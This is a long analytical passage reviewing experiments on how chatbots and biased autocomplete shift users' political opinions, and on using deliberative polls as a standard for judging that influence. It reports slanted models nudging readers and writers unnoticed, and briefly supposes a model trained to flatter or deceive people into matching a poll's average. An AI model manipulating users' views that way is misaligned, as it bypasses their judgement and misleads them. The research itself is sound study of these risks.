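Both events were also left-wing protests. If GPT-4o tends to write sympathetically about any event it describes, its summaries would look liberal here but might look conservative for a protest against taxes. Shu and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation: GPT-4o also used liberal framing by default for anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian. But the researchers did not test how those summaries affected readers, and the ordinary historical account may sometimes be counted as liberal framing. For instance, a summary of a race riot can focus on the victims without having a political slant.

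The researchers chose events that few people know well. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because many people already hold firm views about them. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell also suggests that the modest effects could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. The effects might instead fade within a day, or stop growing once a reader has absorbed the general slant. The experiment can't show which of these happens, because it measured opinions straight after a single reading session.

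### Conversations with a slanted model

A chatbot user can ask about what a summary leaves out. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. The researchers instructed the model to be liberal or conservative, so those slants were assigned rather than defaults.

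In one task, participants learned about one obscure topic that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage), and one that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife conservation law). The table shows, in log-odds, how much further opinions moved than with the neutral version. Positive numbers are shifts to the right, and 0.98 means the odds of a larger rightward shift were about 2.7 times as high.

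| Topic and participants | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, Democrats | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Conservative topic, Republicans | −0.79 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Liberal topic, Democrats | +0.01 (not significant) | +1.44 |
| Liberal topic, Republicans | +0.20 (not significant) | +1.42 |

Members of both parties could therefore move against their usual side. The liberal version seems to have had no extra effect on liberal topics because the neutral version had already moved both parties to the left. The neutral version had refused to take a position on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire. Its answers may still have been slanted, or people may have liked a conservation law once they knew what it was.

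In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They allocated the money, discussed their choices with the model, and could then revise them. Democrats who talked with the conservative version moved 8.4% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans' services. Republicans who talked with the liberal version moved 8.4% in the opposite direction.

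Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques that the three versions used, but they found clear differences in framing. The conservative version wrote more about security and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one wrote more about fairness. This supports the idea that emphasis can influence people, although part of the difference was built into the task, because a model that recommends more money for veterans will almost certainly mention them.

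Only 54% of participants who talked with a partisan version of the model recognised its bias, and those who did seemed to move about as far toward its side as those who did not. The researchers considered knowledge of AI more promising as a protection. They reported that among Democrats discussing conservative topics, those who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less toward the model's side. In other cases, the evidence was at best marginal.

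This is a weak basis for recommending AI education, as the researchers do even though they call their results hypothesis-generating. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the more knowledgeable Democrats were also about six years younger on average. The researchers describe adding AI knowledge to the regression as a control variable, which would show whether more knowledgeable people moved further left or right overall. To test whether the model's slant affected them less, the researchers would instead need to compare the slant's effect on people with more and less knowledge.

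### How far current models' defaults differ

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are old models, and others may have different defaults. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Another AI model then classified each text as supporting the proposal, opposing it or balancing the two sides. The researchers have not yet finished checking these classifications against human judgement.

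The table covers prompts that did not assign a side. It gives the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced or entirely supportive.

| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly entirely supportive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

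No model mostly opposed any of the proposals. Some of the models' support probably came from how the proposals were worded. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which points in the opposite political direction. A user who asks for a text about a proposal may therefore get one that supports it partly because of how they worded the request.

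Grok scored −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal, both conservative positions. Its texts also favored requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models' texts were close to neutral on average. Grok's texts differed most from the other models' on migration, crime and gender.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the models other than Grok as centrist. But the distance measure makes this result more likely, because it gives every party a score of 1 or 2 on either side of zero. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever they were.

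The lean looks clearer in the United States. *IssueBench* (2025), whose method the Swedish study adapted, found models closer to Democratic than Republican voters on all but 3 of 20 issues. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play and placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

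But the result depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test that counted how often models gave only left-leaning arguments. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American midterm races. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports the results of Anthropic's own test of even-handedness. The tests used different versions of GPT and Grok, which may explain some of the differences in their results.

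| Measurement | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish proposals with mostly balanced texts | 77 of 107 | 9 of 107 |
| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 40% |
| Forced choice of a candidate | Democrat, 97% | Republican, 92% |
| Even-handedness score | 89% | 96% |

A forced choice can make a small lean look extreme, because a model that slightly but consistently favours one party will name its candidate every time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* similarly objects that tests requiring models to agree or disagree with short statements may reveal underlying tendencies that models can compensate for in a realistic conversation. OpenAI objected that the midterm study had used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

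The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) examines the answers people actually see. In the last days before the midterms, researchers at Princeton had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts. They asked each question twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

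With memory on, two AI judges who did not know which answers had used memory rated the answers 0.10 standard deviations closer to the user's own party. The preliminary analysis found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so the slant seems to have come from emphasis, as in the history summaries. The shift was tiny, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but it means that Democrats and Republicans who move toward ChatGPT's answer are moving toward slightly different answers. An experiment that gives everyone the same text removes this difference.

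## Writing with biased autocomplete compared with reading the same arguments

Autocomplete proposes the next words as a person types, so a slanted suggestion can become part of the person's own text, whereas someone reading a slanted history summary is reading another author's words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such suggestions change what people think as well as what they write.

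In one experiment, 1,506 Americans were asked to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, and two wrote with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For one of the GPT-3 groups, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad. People in both groups could accept a suggestion with the tab key, ask for a new one or keep typing.

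Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Few simply let the model write for them. On average, participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without its help and took 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. In a survey taken afterwards without the assistant, 45% of the favourable group said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The two assistants shifted survey answers in opposite directions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

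The researchers waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because stating a view at the start might have committed people to it. But the assistant had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants may have misremembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one, which would make it hard for them to notice any influence.

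### Five more topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this up with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people. In the first, as Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. On a five-point scale, these participants ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone.

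That is roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, more than the 9.4-point average in the main study of models built for political persuasion. The comparison is approximate because a five-point question is a coarse measure.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This time the researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier. The people who wrote with the assistant had since moved toward its side, while those who wrote alone had not.

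### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of participants with the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among them. Williams-Ceci's own statement is weaker: attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which may mean only that the average counts them. If the average shift was 0.45 points and the 30% did not move at all, the others must have moved by about 0.64 points:

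0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

So the average can't show whether people who accepted nothing were influenced. Comparing them with people who wrote alone would also be misleading, because they were not a random selection. In the 2023 experiment, participants who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. The second experiment offers a better test because it recorded people's opinions beforehand, so researchers can check how far each person's opinion moved.

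*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect an effect. It analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that for each suggestion people saw on a topic such as loneliness, they wrote about two more words on that topic, not counting any suggested text they accepted. People can therefore reject a suggested sentence and still write about its subject.

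But the writers could also have influenced the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had begun. Someone already writing about loneliness would get more suggestions about loneliness. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence of the assistant's influence. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one devoted more to global connections. However, these comparisons include suggested text that people accepted, and Bhat and colleagues do not present their findings as strictly causal.

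They also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but wrote about fake news, harassment and mental health because the suggestions "weren't wrong". This person had checked that each suggestion was true but hadn't asked why they were all negative. The history summaries could mislead readers in the same way. Another participant disliked the favourable assistant's suggestions and argued against them, so the assistant influenced what this person wrote about without persuading them.

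### Warnings before and explanations after

In the 2026 experiments, about three quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, 30% noticed the imbalance when the assistant contradicted their views, but only 10% did when it supported them. Participants gave these ratings after writing, when some may have moved toward the assistant's side and so found it fairer.

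In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to help, because similar measures have worked against misinformation. Vicente and Matute's warnings had also done little while people were still using the AI, but they helped once the AI was off.

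Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that warnings had little effect on people using a different kind of writing help. Participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion on a political issue and could then edit a version that an AI had written for them. In one experiment with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends, for example, to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers edited the AI's paragraph no more often than those who saw no notice, and they were just as likely to prefer it to their own.

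One possible reason is that people who are warned learn that the suggestions are biased but not what they leave out. A writer who knows that the assistant's suggestions are biased against the death penalty may still see mostly arguments against it. The corrections that worked in the conspiracy experiments rebutted the AI's claims individually, so an explanation that supplied the other side's arguments might work better than one that only revealed the bias.

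### A list of arguments

The first 2026 experiment included a third group, who had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Their views shifted less than those of the people who wrote with the assistant. Unlike *Just the Facts*, which kept the conversation but removed the facts, this comparison tested the arguments without the assistant. If the arguments alone explained the assistant's effect, reading them should have shifted people's views just as far, so encountering them while writing seems to have added to the effect.

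This inference depends on how well the list matched the suggestions. The groups differed in more than one respect:

| Group | When they saw the AI's arguments | Wrote an essay | Could insert the AI's words with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Never | Yes | No |
| List | Before writing | Yes | No |
| Autocomplete | While writing | Yes | Yes |

All three groups wrote an essay, so the experiment did not compare writing with reading alone. People who read the list could use its arguments in their own essays. If people come to believe what they write, some of the list's effect may also have come from writing, and the difference between the groups would then understate the effect of writing.

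Other differences could have exaggerated it:

- Content: the preprint's abstract describes the list as the assistant's suggestions in static form, but the published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, calls them only "similar". The assistant could also fit its arguments to the sentence a person was writing. This may not have mattered much, since personalisation had added little to political persuasion.
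- Length: how much text the assistant showed depended on how often people paused. Someone who saw ten different suggestions of 24 words would have had 240 words of one-sided text to read, twice as much as in a list of five arguments of that length.
- Attention: people can skim a list, but suggestions appear exactly where they are looking. In the 2023 experiment, suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of an average session of about four. Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating them. One participant complained, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."
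- Timing: people read the list before they began, and then had the whole essay in which to think of their own arguments. The assistant could keep making suggestions until they finished.

Suppose that how far people's opinions move depends only on how many arguments they take in, and that people given the list took in half as many as those who wrote with autocomplete. The list group would then move about half as far, even if writing had no effect of its own. The results would look the same as if writing mattered a great deal.

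The preprint's abstract concluded that the assistant influenced people partly because they put biased views into their own writing. The published abstract concludes only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence. The comparison better supports this weaker conclusion, which still assumes that people took in the list about as well as the suggestions.

A stricter experiment would pair each writer with a reader who watches a replay of the writer's session, with the same suggestions appearing in the same order and for the same length of time. The reader would have to judge whether each suggestion was reasonable. If the writers' opinions still shifted more than the readers', differences in content, length and timing could not be the reason, and a difference in attention would be a much less likely one.

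### Why writing might change a person's mind

Williams-Ceci described three possible explanations to Dolan:

- Cognitive dissonance: people feel uncomfortable when what they have written conflicts with what they think, so they adjust their opinion.
- Self-perception: people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have written, much as another reader would.
- Biased scanning: writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and these are the ones that people remember when they answer the survey.

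Writing can change attitudes without any AI. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students at most of the laboratories wrote in favour of raising tuition fees, which students generally opposed. They ended up more favourable to the increase than students who wrote about something neutral.

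Dissonance theory also predicts a larger change among people who feel free to refuse, because the others can tell themselves they had no choice. Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference. This result is also a problem for self-perception theory, since an essay written to order is poor evidence of what its writer thinks. It fits biased scanning more easily, because the arguments come to mind whether or not the writer feels free to refuse.

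But people using autocomplete were writing what was supposed to be their own opinion. Those Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control of the text because they could always reject or change a suggestion, so they had more reason to treat the text as evidence of their views. *Depolarizing American voters* provides some separate support for self-perception, the idea that people infer their views from their own behavior. People given false feedback about their own survey answers came to see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.

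The explanations have different implications for whether people's beliefs follow the evidence. If biased scanning is right, arguments still matter, but people weigh an unbalanced set of them. If self-perception is right, people could move toward a position because they accepted a well-phrased sentence, regardless of the arguments for that position. Researchers could measure truth discrimination here too by testing autocomplete on factual questions with a randomly assigned stance.

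Some participants may not have changed their minds. Someone who has just written an essay in favour of standardised testing may feel awkward about rejecting it in a survey a few minutes later. The researchers mixed in questions on unrelated subjects to hide their purpose. In the 2023 experiment, only about 14% of participants suggested that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. This makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers, but they may still have wanted to be consistent with their essays.

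### What a later survey would add

A survey several weeks later could help separate these possibilities, because people would remember less of what they had written. Neither the 2023 experiment nor the 2026 experiments included one. It would be most useful to survey all three groups from the first 2026 experiment again. If people who had used autocomplete were still closer to the AI's position than those who had read the list, a wish to be consistent would be a less likely explanation. If those two groups now held similar views but both still differed from people who had written alone, the effect of the arguments would have lasted, but the assistant's extra influence would not have.

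If all the differences had disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because genuine changes of opinion fade too. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to make a new decision about donating to charity about four and a half months after a persuasive conversation, and detected no remaining effect from either the AI or professional fundraisers. People who use autocomplete every day would keep seeing new suggestions, so a follow-up after a single essay might underestimate the long-term effect.

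### Writing help without an assigned slant

The assistants in all these autocomplete experiments had instructions to favour one side. Ordinary writing help can also change what a text expresses, but not always in the same direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that extensive use of a model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the question by nearly 70%. In Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, AI help made writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme to readers and made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident.

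The models in that experiment received the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, which indicated what opinion to express. If people come to believe what they write, the first kind of help would draw users toward a shared neutral default, while the second would strengthen the views they already had. Röttger and colleagues measured readers' impressions, not changes in the writers' opinions. But writers often accepted the AI's wording as their own, leaving 77% of its paragraphs unedited and preferring its version to theirs 63% of the time, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better.

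## Policy opinions judged against public deliberation

Policy questions, such as whether to pay every adult $1,000 a month, have no agreed correct answer, so researchers need another standard for judging whether a chatbot has improved someone's opinion. One candidate is how citizens' opinions change when they discuss the question at length under good conditions.

### How a deliberative poll works

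The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers have since held more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. It followed the usual steps:

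1. A random sample of citizens rated policy proposals, 47 in this case, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
2. They received briefing materials with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked these for balance.
3. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 people.
4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
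5. Participants rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire.

A control group of 844 people filled in the same questionnaires without the briefings or discussions. Participants in the discussions did not have to reach a consensus, which reduced the pressure to go along with the group.

Opinions can change a lot over such a weekend. In a 2007 poll in Sofia, the share of participants who thought Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. But the share who thought Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone rose from 60% to 69%. The Deliberative Democracy Lab interprets such changes as showing "the conclusions the public would reach" if people were better informed and more engaged.

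### The case for using polls as a standard

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging chatbots against the opinion changes seen in deliberative polls. They worry that AI could tilt politics toward one side, draw people away from the truth or bypass their judgement, and they think deliberative polls largely avoid these dangers. Talking with people who disagree is not partisan, so people can accept the procedure without first agreeing on where it should lead. Participants also learn facts and arguments they would otherwise have missed, and if they change their minds, they do so mainly for reasons they recognise as their own. If chatbots shift opinions in much the same way, that is some reassurance about their influence.

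This reasoning assumes that the shifts in the polls came mostly from information, reflection and discussion, as Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* They write that an AI's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll would have had on that user. But the polls supply averages, which can hide opposite movements. Suppose a housing proposal gains half a point because renters moved up by 1.5 points and an equal number of homeowners moved down by 0.5. A chatbot that moved everyone up by half a point would match the poll on average while pushing the homeowners the wrong way.

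### Discussing 65 proposals with six models

Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Of the 65 proposals they selected, 29 concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 came from the Meta Community Forum, a poll about how chatbots should behave, including whether they should be as humanlike as possible.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic before and after a conversation. Three quarters discussed the topic itself and could use or edit a ready-made opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. The model's only hidden instruction was not to reveal its name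 or maker. These conversations are therefore closer to a model's default behaviour than those in the persuasion experiments, although someone who asks a chatbot what to think about wealth taxes might get a different kind of answer.

The other quarter chatted about travel. This control group matters especially for the 36 proposals about chatbots, because using one might itself change how people think chatbots should behave.

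The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These figures count movement in either direction, so they are not comparable with the average effects in the persuasion experiments. If one person's rating rises by a point and another's falls by a point, the average change is one point, but the average shift toward either side is zero.

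### Comparing the shifts

The main analysis used average shifts, in three steps:

1. For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far the average rating moved among people who discussed it with a chatbot.
2. They found how far the average had moved among participants in the original deliberative poll.
3. They tested whether the proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more support in the chatbot conversations.

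An invented example with four proposals and two chatbots shows what such a comparison can miss.

| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Shift with chatbot X | Shift with chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| D | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Both chatbots have a correlation of 0.99 with the poll, but chatbot Y raises support for every proposal, including the two that lost support in the poll. A high correlation means the proposals come in a similar order, even if support for some of them moved in opposite directions.

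Hewitt and colleagues found a positive association for both the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). If there were no association, results at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% and 1% of the time, respectively. The travel group showed no significant association for either set of questions (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

The shifts also remained correlated with those in the polls among supporters of each party separately. They are therefore less likely to be the result of a mostly left-leaning group of participants, which is a possible reason for the shift in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment.

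The p-values do not show how strong the association is, but they allow a rough estimate. If each proposal counted as an independent observation, they would correspond to correlations of about 0.43 and 0.42. Squaring these gives about 0.18, so the shifts in the polls would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the chatbot shifts. The true correlations could well be higher. Proposals on the same topic tend to move together (three of them concern ranked-choice voting, in local, state and congressional elections), and a test that allowed for this would need a stronger correlation to reach the same p-value. Random error in the averages also hides part of any real association:

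observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of poll shifts × reliability of chatbot shifts)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.42. The researchers expect that noise has weakened the observed association.

They attribute the association to discussing the policies, since it did not appear in the travel group. But finding a significant association in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. The travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so the random error in its averages was about 1.7 times as large and the same association would have been harder to detect. Some association might also arise without any discussion, because support for a proposal that nearly everyone already favors has little room to rise in either a poll or an experiment. A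 more direct test would be to subtract the travel group's shift from the discussion group's shift on each proposal, then compare the result with the polls.

### Partisan gaps

The deliberative polls reduced polarisation, but the chatbot conversations had no detectable effect on it. In America in One Room, Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 proposals. They moved closer on 22 of these, including 19 where the change was statistically significant (Stanford News, 2021). In Hewitt and colleagues' data, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02). It grew by 0.03 points in the chatbot conversations, well within the range of chance.

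The average opinion can move by the same amount whether or not the gap between the parties narrows. Suppose a group has equal numbers of Democrats, who start at 7, and Republicans, who start at 3. If everyone moves up by half a point, the average rises by half a point and the gap stays at 4. If only the Republicans move, by one point, the average still rises by half a point, but the gap narrows to 3.

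The spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation, rose by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. But the rise was not significantly larger than the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. A larger spread also doesn't necessarily mean more extremism, because the spread can grow when undecided people take sides, even if the most extreme people soften a little. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) measures the spread of opinions and the softening of extreme views separately.

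Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have kept the parties apart, but they have not tested this. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, yet it brought people with opposing leanings closer together. Alternatively, the polls may have worked through something a chatbot lacks. Stanford News describes participants changing their attitudes as they learned how a policy would affect other people in the room.

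Even in the polls, these changes may not last. PolicyEd (2022) notes that participants in America in One Room went back to their old views, which makes the right standard less clear. If the ratings on Sunday afternoon represent the public's informed judgement, people may later have forgotten what they had learned. But they may also have gone back because the weekend's atmosphere had changed their views more than the arguments justified.

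### The same direction for different reasons

A chatbot could produce the same shifts in opinion as a deliberative poll by quite different means, so similar results do not show that it reproduces what happens in the poll. Fishkin and colleagues point out that when earlier polls gave some people only the information, without the discussion, their opinions changed little or not at all. A chatbot supplies information but no discussion with fellow citizens, and in the debunking experiments the information seems to have produced most of the effect.

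Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They recommend also testing whether the model makes people's factual beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

They are more reassured by the similarity of the six models. The researchers tested for differences between models on each of the 12 topics and found a significant one only for emissions targets (p = 0.01). With 12 tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that extreme even if the models have identical effects:

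1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

But the experiment could easily have missed real differences, since only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes on the American questions followed a bell curve, two models' average shifts on a proposal would have to differ by roughly half a point to be significant. That is large, given that the typical individual change was less than one point in either direction. Participants did notice differences in style, rating DeepSeek's answers as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5's as significantly worse on most measures.

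If the models really do have similar effects, a shared slant could also explain it. Hewitt and colleagues cite the finding from *IssueBench* that different models' political biases are highly correlated. A test before Japan's general election in February 2026 shows how this can happen. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (Stanford FSI, 2026) reports that five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to fictitious voters with left-leaning positions. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could access, so a person who consulted all five would have learned very little from their agreement.

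The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows how quickly such agreement loses its value. If the slants of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, six models provide about as much independent evidence as

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 models

The models and the polls could also share a slant. Briefing writers and the companies that train models both draw on published research, journalism and expert opinion. The Deliberative Democracy Lab also makes its briefings public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. If these sources favoured renewable energy more than the evidence warranted, both the poll participants and the chatbot users would move too far toward it, and researchers comparing the two would count this as a success. Comparing the results with the travel group can't rule this out, because its members heard neither set of arguments.

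Researchers could ask people on both sides of each issue to rate the briefings for fairness. If the association were just as strong for proposals whose briefings both sides considered fair, a shared slant would be a less likely explanation. It would still be possible, because both sides might fail to notice a missing argument.

### When a model improves on the poll

Kroner Dale and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match the polls. A model trained that way could get a perfect score by flattering or deceiving people until they reached the right average. The researchers would worry about a correlation near zero, and even more about a negative one, but they say a correlation of one need not be the best result.

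A model may disagree with a poll's results because it knows more than the participants did. Suppose a briefing from 2021 gave a cost for storing solar power that is now too high because prices have fallen. A chatbot with current figures might increase support for a proposal that lost support in the poll, and it would score worse because its information was better. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large disagreements one at a time. They consider a disagreement more suspicious when it would benefit the company that made the model. This could happen with several of the proposals about chatbots, such as one on whether a chatbot should use data about a person's online activity.

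They also left out immigration and several other issues because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. Keeping the standard current would require new polls, which are expensive. The standard also assumes that the opinions of a different random sample would have shifted similarly after its own weekend of discussion.

Using deliberative polls as the standard has other limitations. Somebody has to decide what goes into the briefings, and no selection is completely neutral. Hewitt and colleagues add that the method grew out of Western liberal democracy, so people from Confucian or communitarian traditions may not accept its idea of desirable influence. All participants in the polls and the experiment were American.

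### Whether a fair procedure can stand in for the truth

Suppose a man opposes paying every adult $1,000 a month, then supports it after talking with a chatbot. In a deliberative poll on the same proposal, support had fallen. Whether the chatbot influenced him badly depends partly on what we can learn about a question of value from a fair procedure, such as a deliberative poll.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished several kinds of procedure. A criminal trial has a correct result that doesn't depend on the trial, which is to convict the defendant only if guilty, and even a well-run trial can get it wrong. A series of fair bets has no independently correct result, and any distribution of money it produces is fair because the bets were fair. People who treat a deliberative poll like a trial will use its results differently from people who treat it like the bets.

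A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, would treat the poll as a trial, which can reach the wrong verdict. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism* (2003), holds that moral standards are not made true by approval from any actual or hypothetical point of view. Even a perfectly informed public could be wrong about the cash payments. For a realist, good influence moves people toward the right answer, and does so in a way that depends on the answer being right. The poll matters only as evidence, so the realist needs some reason to think that deliberation usually leads to better answers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends deliberation on those grounds. Fishkin and colleagues explicitly do not. They recommend it for "public will-formation", or clarifying what the people want, which a poll could do well while still being a poor guide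 to what is right.

A realist would also worry about the shared slant. Suppose that the poll moves people toward the right answer on 70% of proposals. A chatbot that does equally well, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the poll's, will agree with it on 58%:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

But a chatbot that is right only half the time could also agree with the poll 58% of the time if it shared some of the poll's mistakes. For example, both might be right on 39% of proposals and both wrong on 19%. The rate of agreement alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish a good chatbot from one that does no better than chance.

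Proceduralists think that how people reach a decision can justify it. Joshua Cohen argued in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that outcomes are democratically legitimate if and only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on them. Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms*, similarly counts a norm as valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. People can apply these tests without knowing the true answer about cash payments, which makes the tests attractive where people disagree deeply about values.

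Rawls's and Cohen's arguments don't straightforwardly support judging a chatbot by a deliberative poll. Rawls pointed out that a procedure such as a series of fair bets makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. A thief can't defend having your money by saying that a fair bet might have produced the same result. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that moves someone to the conclusion of a deliberative poll has not given that person the discussion that would have justified it. Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural because people can accept it without agreeing on which way opinions should move, but they compare the direction of the results. Cohen's test leaves more room for judging a chatbot this way because it depends on what people *could* agree to. But it concerns collective decisions such as laws, and a citizen whose private opinion differs from the public's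 considered view has done nothing illegitimate.

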